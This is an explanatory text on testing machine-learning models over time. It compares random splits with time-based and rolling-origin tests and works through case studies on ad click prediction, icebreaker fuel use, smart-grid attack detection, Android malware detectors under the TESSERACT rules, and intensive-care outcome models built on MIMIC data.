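Suppose a tester averages a model's scores over K periods. Let σ_B be the standard deviation of the model's true score from one period to another, and σ_W the standard error of the measured score within one period. If the periods are independent, the variance of the average is

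σ_B²/K + σ_W²/K

More cases per period reduce σ_W, but only more periods reduce the first term. The older logistic regression's four scores have a standard deviation of 0.0077, nearly all of it from differences between days. Taking this as σ_B gives the following standard errors for the average:

| Days | Impressions per day | Standard error of the average AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 40,000 | 0.0043 |
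| 4 | 4,000,000 | 0.0039 |
| 4 | 40,000,000 | 0.0039 |
| 16 | 40,000 | 0.0022 |
| 16 | 4,000,000 | 0.0019 |

Sixteen days with 40,000 impressions each, 640,000 in total, give a more precise average than four days with 160 million. Four scores also give only a rough estimate of σ_B, so a 95% confidence interval for the four-day average must extend about 3.2 standard errors, or 0.012, either way. That 0.012 is nearly as large as the gap between the random split and the nearest day at the first cut date.

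These figures are rough. The four days differ in distance from the cut date, so the 0.0077 includes any effect of the model ageing. Consecutive days may also resemble each other, in which case they give less information than four independent days would.

Comparing two models on the same days needs fewer periods because a hard day lowers both scores. σ_B is then the variation in the difference between the models' scores. For the two logistic regressions, this difference was 0.0020 on one day and 0.0016 on the next, even though both scores moved by about 0.015.

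Liu found something similar at the scale of hours when using recent data to correct the models' probabilities. Liu tried Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve that converts old probabilities into new ones, and isotonic regression, which instead fits a series of steps that never go down. Liu refitted each correction for each test day on the preceding six hours, which contained 600,000 to 1 million impressions. Even so, the correction increased calibration error in 14 to 17 of 48 cases, depending on the seed.

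The worst case was the older logistic regression on 29 October. Platt scaling was fitted to a large sample, but all of it came from the previous evening, when the model's predictions were 0.7 percentage points too low on average. The correction therefore raised the predictions for 29 October, which were already 0.3 points too high, and doubled the calibration error from 0.0054 to 0.0112.

Using 12 hours of data instead of one reduced the number of harmful corrections from 13–17 to 3–5 out of 36. Most of the improvement came from the longer span rather than the larger sample. When Liu thinned the 12-hour samples to the size of the one-hour samples, typically 93,000 impressions, the thinned samples kept 88% of the advantage. With 24 hours of data, however, the number of harmful corrections was 9–11.

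Confidence intervals based only on the test cases don't account for variation between training seeds. Liu resampled blocks of impressions and found that 43 of the 48 changes in calibration error were statistically significant. But 20 of those 43 changes were within the variation between seeds.

### When the training data contain the test case's neighbours

A random split can also go wrong because cases close together in time are nearly identical. Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models*, using 3.9 million records from a Canadian Coast Guard icebreaker, taken once a second during steady cruising between August 2024 and June 2025. The models predict the rate of fuel use from the ship's speed, the wind and waves, and how deep the ship sits in the water.

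The score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average of the test data, and negative for anything worse than that. Chittamuru and colleagues tested several linear models, including ridge regression, and two models built from decision trees (a random forest and XGBoost). They compared a random split with a time-based split that kept the last fifth of the records for testing. They also tuned the models' settings and tested them on each of five continuous blocks of the earlier records, training on the other four each time.

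| Model | Random split, default settings | Last fifth, default settings | Five earlier blocks, tuned | Last fifth, tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random forest | 0.99 | −0.36 | 0.41 | 0.37 to 0.50 |
| XGBoost | 0.98 | −0.10 | 0.46 | 0.00 to 0.69 |
| Ridge regression | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.84 |

Under the random split, the training data nearly always include records from a second or so before and after each test record. A tree model can memorise these neighbours and predict the test record almost exactly. A linear model has too few parameters to do this. Repeating the random split doesn't reveal the problem, because every repetition has the same flaw. Over ten repetitions, each model's typical error varied by less than 0.1 litres an hour.

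The block test helps to separate this leakage from ageing. Most blocks have training data from both before and after them, but few test records have close neighbours in the training data. The random forest still averages only 0.41. Since it didn't have to predict the future for most blocks, this low score must come mainly from the missing neighbours and from conditions specific to each block. Once tuned, the forest does about as well on the last fifth as on the earlier blocks. The −0.36 is therefore due in large part to the default settings, and there is no clear sign that the forest aged.

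Ridge regression's improvement from 0.80 to 0.84 is also less impressive than it looks. It averaged only 0.53 on the earlier blocks, so the last fifth was probably an easy period for it. The ship's draft (how deep it sits in the water) varied in the training data but stayed constant during that period.

Chittamuru and colleagues tested whether ridge regression's lead over the tree models could be due to chance. They divided the last fifth of the data into 100 stretches and found a significant advantage for ridge regression in all 18 comparisons, but all the stretches came from one period with one draft. When the models also had the ship's speed through the water, XGBoost did better than ridge regression on the earlier blocks, 0.75 to 0.64, while ridge regression did better on the last fifth. Which model is better depends on the period, so a significant result in one period doesn't show which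 model will do better in another.

### Repeating the test with several cut dates

A rolling-origin test shows how much a result depends on the cut date. Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026) ran one in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* on a random forest that detects attacks on electricity networks. The model classifies half-second windows of network traffic and electrical measurements as normal operation or one of five kinds of attack. The score, macro-F1, ranges from 0 to 1. It balances missed cases against false alarms for each class, then averages over the classes.

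The forest scored 0.96 under a random split and 0.80 when Hoque and colleagues trained it on the first 75% of the windows and tested it on the last 25%. They then used eight cut dates between 50% and 85% of the way through the data, testing on the 15% that followed each cut. The scores averaged 0.88, with a spread of 0.06, and ranged from 0.77 to 0.97. A tester who used only one cut date could have reported almost no loss or a loss of nearly 0.2, depending on the date.

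All five types of model that Hoque and colleagues compared scored 0.05 to 0.12 lower in the repeated test than under the random split. A neural network that reads five consecutive windows had the highest score under the random split, 0.99, but fell to 0.87, slightly below two simpler models. The choice among the four non-linear models made little difference, since their scores were within 0.03 of each other across the eight cut dates.

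The eight scores are not independent, however. If the cut dates are evenly spaced, consecutive test blocks share two thirds of their windows, and the second half of the data can fit only three non-overlapping blocks. Dividing the spread of 0.06 by √3 is therefore more realistic than dividing it by √8, and raises the standard error of the average from 0.02 to 0.035.

Scores generally fell at later cut dates, which Hoque and colleagues take as direct evidence of drift. But they trained a new model for each cut date and tested each model only on the windows that followed, so the later windows may have been harder to classify.

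Each recording also lasts only minutes, which leaves very little time for anything to drift. Because each class comes from its own recording, the model may recognise the recording instead of the attack. Every training and test set contains parts of the same recordings, so no choice of cut date fixes this.

A rolling-origin test is stronger when the cut dates are far enough apart that the test periods don't overlap. The tester should also choose the cut dates before seeing any scores and report all the results. Where cases close together in time are alike, a gap between the training and test periods keeps near-copies of training cases out of the test.

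### What random splits are good for

Random splits remain common. *Aeolus* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared seven benchmarks for models that use tabular data, and only two, including its own, used time-based splits. Chittamuru and colleagues call random splits a well-justified default for independent cases. Such splits measure how well a model interpolates, or predicts new cases under conditions covered by its training data.

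Sometimes the user only needs to fill gaps left when the icebreaker's fuel meter drops out for a few scattered seconds, and a model can do this using records from just before and after. The random split is a fair test of that task, and 0.99 is a relevant score. The block test would be fairer for a dropout of several hours, and planning next year's voyages requires a test on later data.

A random split is also a useful baseline, because a model that does badly even on cases from its own training period has a problem other than age. But Liu's random test set mixes all ten days, while each later score comes from a single day, so their difference doesn't isolate the effect of time. Liu suggests comparing both kinds of training on the same target day. For 26 October, one model would be trained only on earlier days and the other on an equally large random sample of all the days, and both would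 be tested on the same held-out impressions from the 26th. The difference between their scores would show how much the random split gains from training on the test day and later days, regardless of how hard that day was to predict.

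## Android malware: rules for a fair test by month of release

Malware is software written to do harm, such as an app that steals passwords. Researchers have trained many models to recognise it from an app's code, and by the late 2010s some published results suggested that the problem was nearly solved for Android phones. One detector, MaMaDroid, had a reported F1 score of up to 0.99.

F1 combines two quantities. Recall is the share of the malware that a detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged apps that really are malware. With R for recall and P for precision,

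F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

which is high only when both are high.

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) traced the 0.99 to a test on a collection that was 86% malware. MaMaDroid's developers had used ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the apps at random into ten parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other nine. Pendlebury and colleagues tried the detector on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. When they trained it on the 2014 apps and tested it on the later ones, its F1 was 0.32.

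"TESSERACT: Eliminating Experimental Bias in Malware Classification across Space and Time" proposed three rules for a fair test, which other malware researchers have since adopted. All training apps must be older than all test apps, the malware and the harmless apps must come from the same period, and the test set must contain a realistic share of malware.

In an extended version of the study, also titled *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) applied the rules to 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018, of which 26,387 were malware. They tested two detectors that use the same features, such as the permissions an app requests. Drebin draws a linear boundary between malware and harmless apps, and DeepDrebin is a neural network. The table gives F1 scores from both versions of the study, all with 10% malware in the training and test data.

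| Test design | Drebin, to 2016 | MaMaDroid, to 2016 | Drebin, to 2018 | DeepDrebin, to 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Test includes apps older than the training apps | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Malware and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on later years | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

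Kan and colleagues put the loss at up to 50%. On the longer dataset, Drebin's F1 score falls by 38 points, or 45%, from the first row to the last, and DeepDrebin's falls by 48 points, or 57%. But DeepDrebin's score of 0.36 in the last row looks too low. Kan and colleagues count 17,891 errors for DeepDrebin over the four test years and 16,452 for Drebin, so their F1 scores should be within a few points of each other.

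### Training before testing

Malware comes in families, groups of programs that share much of their code. A random split usually puts at least one member of each family in the training data, so the detector can recognise the others by their shared code. The icebreaker models had the same advantage when records a second apart were split between the training and test data. When a new family appears in use, none of its members are in the training data.

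Testing on older apps also breaks the rule, though less obviously. An antivirus company may well want to know whether a new detector still catches old threats, and Kan and colleagues allow this as a separate test. But a detector trained on one variant of an old family will probably recognise the others, so a good score on old apps doesn't show how well it will detect next year's malware.

The rule covers the dates of the apps but not the dates of their labels. An app from 2014 may carry a label that antivirus companies settled on only in 2015. A detector trained on that label uses information that nobody had at the end of 2014, even though every training app is older than every test app.

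### Malware and harmless apps from the same months

Suppose a researcher trains a detector on malware from a 2013 archive and harmless apps taken from a store in 2016. Android adds built-in functions with each release, and an app from 2013 can't call a function that appeared in 2015. The detector can learn that any app calling such a function is harmless. It will then do very well on a test set with the same mismatch in dates, without having learned anything about what makes an app harmful.

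On the three-year dataset, mismatched periods raised Drebin's score from 0.58 to 0.77 and MaMaDroid's from 0.32 to 0.65. On the five-year dataset, they lowered Drebin's from 0.47 to 0.30 and hardly changed DeepDrebin's. Scores can fall because a shortcut helps only while it holds in the test set. Once newer malware also calls the newer functions, a detector that treats those functions as a sign of a harmless app will miss it. Breaking the rule can make a detector look either better or worse than it is.

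Kan and colleagues consider the rule essential for the test data and advisable for the training data. If only the training data has a mismatch, the detector may learn a shortcut, but a fair test set will then reveal it.

### A realistic share of malware

Precision depends on how common malware is. If a detector flags a share r of the malware and a share f of the harmless apps, and malware makes up a share π of all apps, then

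P = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

If a detector catches 80% of malware and raises a false alarm on 2% of harmless apps, then among 1,000 apps with 10% malware it flags 80 of the 100 malicious apps and 18 of the 900 harmless ones. Its precision is 80/98, or 0.82. With 50% malware, the same detector flags 400 malicious and 10 harmless apps, and its precision is 0.98.

| Malware in the test set | Precision | F1 | F1 from flagging every app |
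| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

When 90% of the test apps are malware, a program that labels every app malicious gets a higher F1 than this fairly good detector. Such a test can hide ageing almost completely. Pendlebury and colleagues used 90% malware in both training and test. Drebin's F1 fell only from 0.98 in cross-validation to 0.94 in a test on later years, and MaMaDroid's fell from 0.97 to 0.96. Drebin's 0.94 is no better than the F1 a program would get by labelling every app malicious.

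Developers may, however, freely choose the share of malware in the training data. More malware in training makes a detector more likely to flag an app, which raises recall and lowers precision. Kan and colleagues chose the share using only the last four months of the training year, so that no test data influenced the choice. Raising the share from 10% to 20% improved DeepDrebin's average F1 over the first two test years from 0.64 to 0.68.

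Pendlebury and colleagues found estimates of the share of Android apps that are malware ranging from 6% to 18.8%, and settled on 10%. Several members of the TESSERACT group have since questioned whether that still holds. For *Breaking Out from the TESSERACT* (2025), later revised as *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues drew new samples of Google Play apps from 2021 to 2023. In a sample drawn without regard to the labels, only about 0.8% of the apps were malware. If that is closer to the true share on Google Play, a detector's precision in use will be much lower than in a test with 10% malware.

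Chow and colleagues also built two larger samples, each with 19,645 malicious apps but with different numbers of harmless ones. Drebin's average F1 was 0.59 on the sample with 42% malware and 0.43 on the one with 10%.

### One number for a four-year curve

Kan and colleagues scored their detectors separately for each month from January 2015 to December 2018. To compare such curves, Pendlebury and colleagues had introduced AUT, the area under the performance curve over time. If f(k) is the score in test month k and there are N months,

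AUT = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(k) + f(k+1)] / 2

with the sum running from k = 1 to N − 1. Each term is the average of two neighbouring months. Dividing by N − 1 keeps the result between 0 and 1. The score can be any measure on that scale, though malware researchers mostly use F1.

Here are two invented detectors:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
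| Steady decline | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Sudden drop | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.35 |

AUT is (0.85 + 0.75 + 0.65 + 0.55)/4 = 0.70 for the first detector and (0.75 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.55)/4 = 0.70 for the second. A company that needs a score of at least 0.70 could run the first detector for three months and the second for four. If the company retrains every two months, the first detector is clearly better.

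A detector that scored 0.70 in every month would also have the same AUT. AUT measures the average level of performance, though it is often called a measure of robustness over time. A mediocre detector whose performance stays constant can therefore have a higher AUT than a good one whose performance declines. AUT also weights every month equally, however few apps it contains, except for the first and last months, which count half.

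Kan and colleagues deal with part of this by computing AUT over shorter windows. These are their values by quarter, from first to fourth, for detectors trained on 2014 and then frozen:

| Test year | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | 0.75, 0.74, 0.74, 0.62 | 0.72, 0.70, 0.69, 0.67 |
| 2016 | 0.50, 0.53, 0.57, 0.41 | 0.59, 0.56, 0.60, 0.41 |
| 2017 | 0.31, 0.33, 0.46, 0.44 | 0.23, 0.26, 0.44, 0.44 |
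| 2018 | 0.40, 0.43, 0.55, 0.14 | 0.37, 0.41, 0.52, 0.13 |

Over all 48 months, AUT is 0.50 for Drebin and 0.49 for DeepDrebin. Neither figure shows the partial recovery after month 28 (April 2017) or the collapse at the end of 2018. A two-year test would have favoured DeepDrebin, 0.64 to 0.61. The first version of TESSERACT did stop after two years, and its neural network seemed to age more slowly than the other detectors. Kan and colleagues withdrew that as a general claim once they had results for the longer period.

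In the first two years, the detectors mainly lost recall, missing more and more of the new malware without flagging many more harmless apps as malicious. Precision held steady until month 24 and then fell.

### Was the malware simply harder to detect?

The two curves rise and fall almost together, which could mean that some months were hard for any detector. When Kan and colleagues retrained the detectors every month on all the apps up to that point, AUT over the same 48 months rose to 0.79 for Drebin and 0.82 for DeepDrebin. Harder months can't account for those gains of 29 and 33 points.

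As with the portraits, though, the later detectors had more data as well as newer data. They also had an unrealistic supply of labels. Full retraining used 201,490 labels, or about 138 a day, and Kan and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can check only 80 apps a day by hand. Labelling only the 1% of apps with the least certain predictions each month, 1,993 in total, raised AUT to 0.63 for Drebin and 0.65 for DeepDrebin, which is nearly half the benefit of full retraining.

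A better comparison would hold the amount of training data roughly constant. *TESSERACT* has no such test, but one can be pieced together because Chow and colleagues used a dataset with exactly the same counts of malware and harmless apps and the same span of years. They trained each detector on one year and tested it on the next. The table compares the AUT scores from those tests with the yearly scores of the detectors that Kan and colleagues froze after 2014.

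| Test year | Drebin, trained on 2014 | Drebin, trained on previous year | DeepDrebin, trained on 2014 | DeepDrebin, trained on previous year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| 2016 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| 2017 | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| 2018 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.82 |

In the 2015 row, both studies trained on 2014 data and tested on 2015 data, so the difference of 0.03 gives a rough idea of how much their implementations differ. The gaps in the later rows are much larger, between 0.16 and 0.45, so the 2014 detectors had gone out of date, at least for apps gathered this way.

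### How the apps got into the collection

All these apps come from AndroZoo, an archive at the University of Luxembourg. It downloads apps from Google Play and other stores and submits them to VirusTotal, a service that runs each file through many antivirus programs. Kan and colleagues counted an app as harmless if no program flagged it and as malware if at least four did.

They left out the apps in between, which are presumably the hardest to classify, since the antivirus programs disagree about them. A detector in use has to deal with these apps too. Chow and colleagues found that a threshold of four keeps only 44% of the flagged apps in AndroZoo, and a threshold of 15, which some researchers use, keeps 14%. They recommended four in the first version of their study but two in the revised version.

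Kan and colleagues deliberately simplified the test by standardising the share of malware to between 8% and 12% in every month, so the curves can't show the effect of a real change in how common malware is.

Estimates are less certain for months with few apps. Kan and colleagues had more than 1,000 apps a month except in the last quarter of 2016, when AndroZoo collected fewer. If 10% of the apps are malicious, a month in that quarter has at most about 100 malicious apps, so a recall near 50% has a standard error of at least 5 percentage points. The drop to 0.41 for both detectors in that quarter is therefore less precise than two decimal places imply.

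The dataset also combines two rounds of sampling. Its makers told Chow and colleagues that they had sampled the apps from 2014 to 2016 in early 2018 and those from 2017 and 2018 in early 2019. Apps from the second round begin after month 24, exactly where precision starts to fall and just before the lowest scores of 2017. Malware may have changed at the start of 2017, but a change in what the archive held between the two rounds could have produced the same curve.

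Kan and colleagues ran the same kind of test on EMBER, a public dataset of Windows programs, training on the first three months of 2017. F1 fell after January 2018 and stayed lower. But EMBER's creators had deliberately changed the dataset's composition by putting more elusive malware into the 2018 part, so the fall can't be used to measure how fast Windows malware changes.

### Labels that mature late

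Antivirus programs don't recognise all new malware immediately. An app that none of them flags in its first week may be flagged by ten a few months later. Verdicts settle after about a year, according to earlier research that both versions of *TESSERACT* rely on. Pendlebury and colleagues ended their dataset at December 2016 partly for this reason.

Immature labels can make a score too high or too low. The earlier detector flags 80 of 100 malicious apps and 18 of 900 harmless ones, for an F1 of 0.81. If no antivirus program has yet caught 25 of the malicious apps, the tester counts them as harmless.

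- If the detector catches 20 of those 25, as it does with malware in general, the tester records them as false alarms. It now appears to have 60 correct detections, 38 false alarms and 15 misses, and its F1 is 0.69.
- If the detector misses the same apps as the antivirus programs, it may catch only 5 of the 25. It then has 75 correct detections, 23 false alarms and no misses, and its F1 is 0.87.

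A test that includes very recent apps can show a sudden fall or improvement in performance that will disappear when someone repeats the test with the same detector and apps but later labels.

The strangest result in the four-year experiment is the fall from above 0.5 to about 0.14 in the last quarter of 2018, which may reflect how the apps were labelled and collected. Kan and colleagues consider their labels reliable because the apps end in December 2018 and verdicts settle within a year. That reasoning is good if they fetched the verdicts again later. If the labels date from the sampling in early 2019, some apps were only weeks old when they were labelled. The newest apps also had to reach the archive very soon after they were created, so they are an unusual sample. The quarter is weak evidence about ageing until someone has checked both points.

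The same delay affects monthly retraining. A company that retrains at the end of March doesn't yet have settled verdicts on that month's apps. The AUT of about 0.8 with full retraining is best taken as an upper limit, as Kan and colleagues describe it.

### Whether the decay curves survive the reassessment

Chow and colleagues first ran five detectors on two well-known collections, APIGraph and Transcendent. All five did better on APIGraph, even though both collections cover 2014 to 2018 and follow the three rules. Averaged over four pairs of consecutive years, Drebin's AUT was 0.86 on APIGraph and 0.70 on Transcendent, which appears to be the set that Kan and colleagues used.

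Part of the answer is where the apps came from. Nearly all of APIGraph's harmless apps were on Google Play, while 82% of its malware came from VirusShare, a malware archive. To show how much such a difference can raise a detector's score, Chow and colleagues trained Drebin on harmless apps from Google Play and malware from other stores. It got an F1 of 0.90 on a test set built the same way, but only 0.08 when they swapped the sources in the test set, because it had mostly learned to tell the stores apart.

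The Transcendent apps have a milder form of the problem. Google Play carried 95% of the harmless apps but only 49% of the malware, while the app store Anzhi carried 3% of the harmless apps and 38% of the malware. If the mix of stores changed from year to year, some of the apparent ageing could come from the model relying on signs of which store an app came from. Retraining would fix that too, so the gains from newer training data don't rule it out. Chow and colleagues advise taking both kinds of app from the same store.

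The apps' release dates are also uncertain. Kan and colleagues dated each app by a timestamp in its files, which records when someone last modified the code. For 25,000 apps, they compared this timestamp with the date when VirusTotal first received the app, and the two always matched. But Chow and colleagues found that developers or others tend to submit apps to VirusTotal soon after building them, so a match doesn't establish when an app reached a store. They prefer the store's date or, if that is unavailable, the date when AndroZoo downloaded the app. For Google Play, the typical delay between publication and download was five days.

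Chow and colleagues trained all five detectors on apps from 2016 and tested them on apps from 2017 and 2018. Performance was stable when they used file dates, but every detector declined more through 2017 and the first half of 2018 when they used download dates. The usual tests may therefore have understated ageing, but this is uncertain because the five-day delay applies to Google Play and half of the malware came from elsewhere. Nobody can redraw the original curve from 2014 with download dates, because AndroZoo was only just starting then and has none from 2015 for these apps.

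File dates also make the test hard to repeat. When Chow and colleagues applied the original sampling rules to the AndroZoo archive as it stood in 2025, they got a different mix of malware families for the same years. The archive had since added many apps with old file dates. When they excluded apps added after the original sampling, the mix came closer to that of the original dataset.

The choice of training year also matters. DeepDrebin's score on the following year ranges from 0.52 to 0.82, and Drebin scores higher in two of the four years. Chow and colleagues recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation of AUT over several training years, which amounts to a rolling-origin test. By this measure they rank HCC, a newer neural network, first on the Transcendent apps with 0.71, ahead of Drebin with 0.70. With only four test years and standard deviations of 0.07 and 0.06, that lead is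 very weak evidence that HCC is better.

The evidence that performance declines is stronger than the evidence for how much or when. Detectors trained on apps from 2014 did much worse than those trained on more recent apps when both were tested on the same later years, and dating apps more carefully showed a decline where the usual dates had shown none. The figure of up to 50%, the recovery in 2017 and the collapse in late 2018 all come from one collection of apps, one training year and one way of dating apps.

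For their own dataset of 2021 to 2023, Chow and colleagues took apps only from Google Play, dated them by upload and used a threshold of two detections. The five detectors' average scores on the year after training ranged from 0.27 to 0.46, well below their scores on the older apps. The lower threshold brings in more doubtful cases, so these results don't necessarily mean that newer malware is changing faster. Few earlier results allow a comparison, because only seven of 42 Android malware datasets that Chow and colleagues reviewed had been split by date in more than one way by their creators.

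## Hospital records by year of admission: changes in care, in record-keeping and in who is counted

Hospitals that publish records for research usually remove or alter the dates, because dates can help someone identify a patient. The public dataset MIMIC-III, for example, covers about 38,600 adults treated at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2012. Its makers shifted all of each patient's dates by the same random amount, to between 2100 and 2200. A researcher can still see that a blood test came six hours after admission, but not which of two patients arrived first, so a time-based split is impossible.

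### A new record system in 2008

Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, obtained permission to use the real year of care. They predicted whether each of 21,877 patients would die during their first stay in intensive care and whether that stay would last more than three days. The models used laboratory results and vital signs from the first 24 hours. They included only stays of at least 36 hours, so at least 12 hours separated the prediction from the outcome.

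They trained the models in four ways:

- on a random split that ignored the year
- on 2001 and 2002 only, as if the hospital never updated its model
- on the year just before each test year
- on all the years before each test year

In 2008, the hospital replaced its record system, CareVue, with MetaVision, and every measurement got a new identifier. Heart rate changed from item 211 to item 220045. A model trained on CareVue records still read heart rate from item 211, which was now always empty, so its input was the same as if nobody had measured the patient's heart rate.

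To address this, Nestor and colleagues sorted the 181 measurements by hand into 68 clinical concepts, such as heart rate and blood glucose, so that old and new identifiers fell in the same group. The table gives the AUROC for predicting death when they retrained each model every year on all earlier data. Averages are over the test years from 2003 on, with the standard deviation between years. The largest drop is the fall in AUROC from 2003 to the worst later year. LSTM and GRU-D are recurrent neural networks, and GRU-D has a built-in way to handle missing measurements.

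| Model | Average, raw items | Average, clinical concepts | Largest drop, raw items | Largest drop, clinical concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.64 ± 0.07 | 0.81 ± 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 ± 0.13 | 0.85 ± 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.68 ± 0.13 | 0.77 ± 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.75 ± 0.06 | 0.79 ± 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

For length of stay, grouping reduced the random forest's largest drop from 0.10 to 0.03. Automatic methods worked less well. Compressing the raw items into 68 numbers gave lower scores than using them unchanged. Matching the items' descriptions to a medical vocabulary helped logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat, but not the random forest or the LSTM.

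Yearly retraining didn't solve the problem quickly, although GRU-D began to recover after about two years of new data. Records from before the switch still made up most of the training set. Even for the 2012 test, seven of the eleven training years came entirely from before the switch.

A random split largely hides the problem, because it puts records from both systems into the training data. With raw items, the random forest had an AUROC of 0.82 under a random split and averaged 0.76 on later years. With clinical concepts, the two figures were 0.86 and 0.85.

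The patients didn't suddenly change in 2008, and grouping the identifiers recovered most of the lost performance. The drop of 0.29 therefore comes mainly from record-keeping and is weak evidence of how fast intensive care changes. A hospital running the model without this grouping would still have seen the full drop.

Chance may explain much of the smaller drops that remain after grouping. There were about 1,800 stays a year. If 7% to 10% of those patients died, an AUROC of 0.85 measured on one year's cases has a standard error of about 0.02, which is as large as the random forest's entire spread between years. The largest drop is also the worst of nine comparisons. If the true score had stayed constant from 2003 to 2012, chance alone would make the largest drop about 0.03 on average, and 0.06 or more about one time in ten.

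The measure also depends heavily on the score in the first year, 2003. Logistic regression's largest drop was only 0.01, although its scores had a standard deviation of 0.03, so 2003 was probably one of its weaker years.

### Which predictions declined

A successor dataset, MIMIC-IV, places each patient in one of four three-year groups, from 2008–2010 to 2017–2019. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2022) used these groups to test neural networks that predict four outcomes from the information available four hours after a patient enters intensive care. All the records come from MetaVision, so the 2008 switch to that system can't affect the results.

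The researchers trained networks on patients admitted in 2008–2010 and tested them on every admission group. They also trained new networks on each later group and tested them on the same patients as the old ones, so results can be compared along both the rows and the columns of a drift matrix. Predictions of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, worsened most, with AUROC falling by 0.090 in 2017–2019 (95% confidence interval 0.080 to 0.101). Predictions of long stays also worsened noticeably, while those of death and mechanical ventilation held up better.

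Guo and colleagues didn't investigate why the outcomes differed, but their patient counts may help explain it. For sepsis and ventilation, they excluded patients who already had the outcome when the network made its prediction. The table shows what share of all patients remained eligible and how many of those later had the outcome.

| Outcome | Eligible, 2008–2010 | Eligible, 2017–2019 | Had outcome, 2008–2010 | Had outcome, 2017–2019 |
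| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death within 7 days | 100% | 100% | 7.4% | 7.2% |
| Stay over 3 days | 100% | 100% | 29.8% | 35.2% |
| Ventilation within 24 hours | 74% | 73% | 10.2% | 11.4% |
| Sepsis within 7 days | 60% | 71% | 12.7% | 10.6% |

The share of patients eligible for the sepsis test was between 59% and 60% in the first three periods and then rose to 71%. Fewer patients may have arrived with sepsis, or staff may have started to record its signs later. If they did, the test now included some patients whom the rule would once have excluded, and part of the 0.090 loss could come from this change in who counted as a new case. To check, one could exclude everyone who developed sepsis within a few hours of the prediction, in all periods, and see whether the loss shrinks.

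The loss looks modest in practice. Guo and colleagues considered 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, and a rule that flags anyone with a predicted risk above 10%.

| Trained on | Tested on | Missed cases | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 4 | 25 |
| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 3 | 29 |
| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

The networks trained on data from 2008–2016 miss one fewer case than those trained on data from 2017–2019 but raise six more false alarms, so neither set is clearly better. The 2008–2016 networks had no labelled patients from the test period, but they were trained on more than twice as many patients.

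Guo and colleagues also tried five training methods meant to make the networks more robust. Most of these push a network towards patterns that are the same in every training period. For three of the methods, they also tried a version that used up to 1,500 patients from 2017–2019 without their outcomes. Some of the resulting networks did slightly better than networks trained in the ordinary way on 2008–2016, and others did slightly worse. The settings that worked best during tuning tended to give the special methods very little influence. Yao and colleagues had a similar result with 13 methods on their benchmark. A method that favours patterns shared by past periods gives no protection when one of those patterns later breaks for the first time.

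Adding newer labelled data, so that the training set ended in 2016 instead of 2010, raised AUROC on 2017–2019 admissions by up to 0.049. This comparison does not separate the effect of newer data from the effect of more data.

*EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* cites a widely used sepsis model from the software company Epic, which was developed on data from 2013 to 2015. On 2018–2019 data from Michigan Medicine, the model performed below expectations and set off many false alarms. The test data came from a different hospital as well as a later period, so it's unclear how much of the shortfall was due to the passage of time.

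### All past data or a recent window

After a change like the one in 2008, training on old records might do more harm than good. Zhou and colleagues built a framework called EMDOT (Evaluation on Medical Datasets Over Time) that can test whether it does. At each date, EMDOT trains one model on all past data and another on only the four most recent periods, which are years for most of the datasets and months for the two on COVID-19.

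The window holds fewer cases than the full history, so EMDOT also trains a model on a random sample of all past data that is the same size as the window. Suppose the window model gets 80% of later cases right, the model trained on all past data 83%, and the sample model 78%. Compared with the sample model, using recent cases adds 2 points and using more cases adds 5, so the hospital should keep its old records in the training data. If the sample model scored only 70%, the old records would be much less useful case for case, but the model trained on all past data would still be the most accurate.

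Using all past data was often best on the six data sources, but using only a recent window could do better on some of them. A short window is risky when the outcome is rare. The MIMIC-IV data that Zhou and colleagues used contain 3,334 deaths over 12 years, so a four-year window would contain only about 1,100 on average.

Some of the datasets also showed sudden drops in performance. Zhou and colleagues plotted scores over time next to changes in the data, such as changes in the recorded features, to look for explanations.

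If a feature disappears in the year when scores fall, its loss is a plausible cause, but something else may have changed that year. A tester can check by removing the feature from every year and repeating the test. If the sudden fall remains, the loss of the feature wasn't the cause.

At the moment of a sudden change, it makes no difference whether a model is trained on all past data or only a recent window. On the day the Boston hospital switched systems, no training set contained MetaVision records. Only translating the new identifiers into the old ones, or both into shared concepts, would have helped immediately. A four-year window would have dropped the last CareVue records about four years after the switch, while a training set with all past data would have kept them indefinitely.

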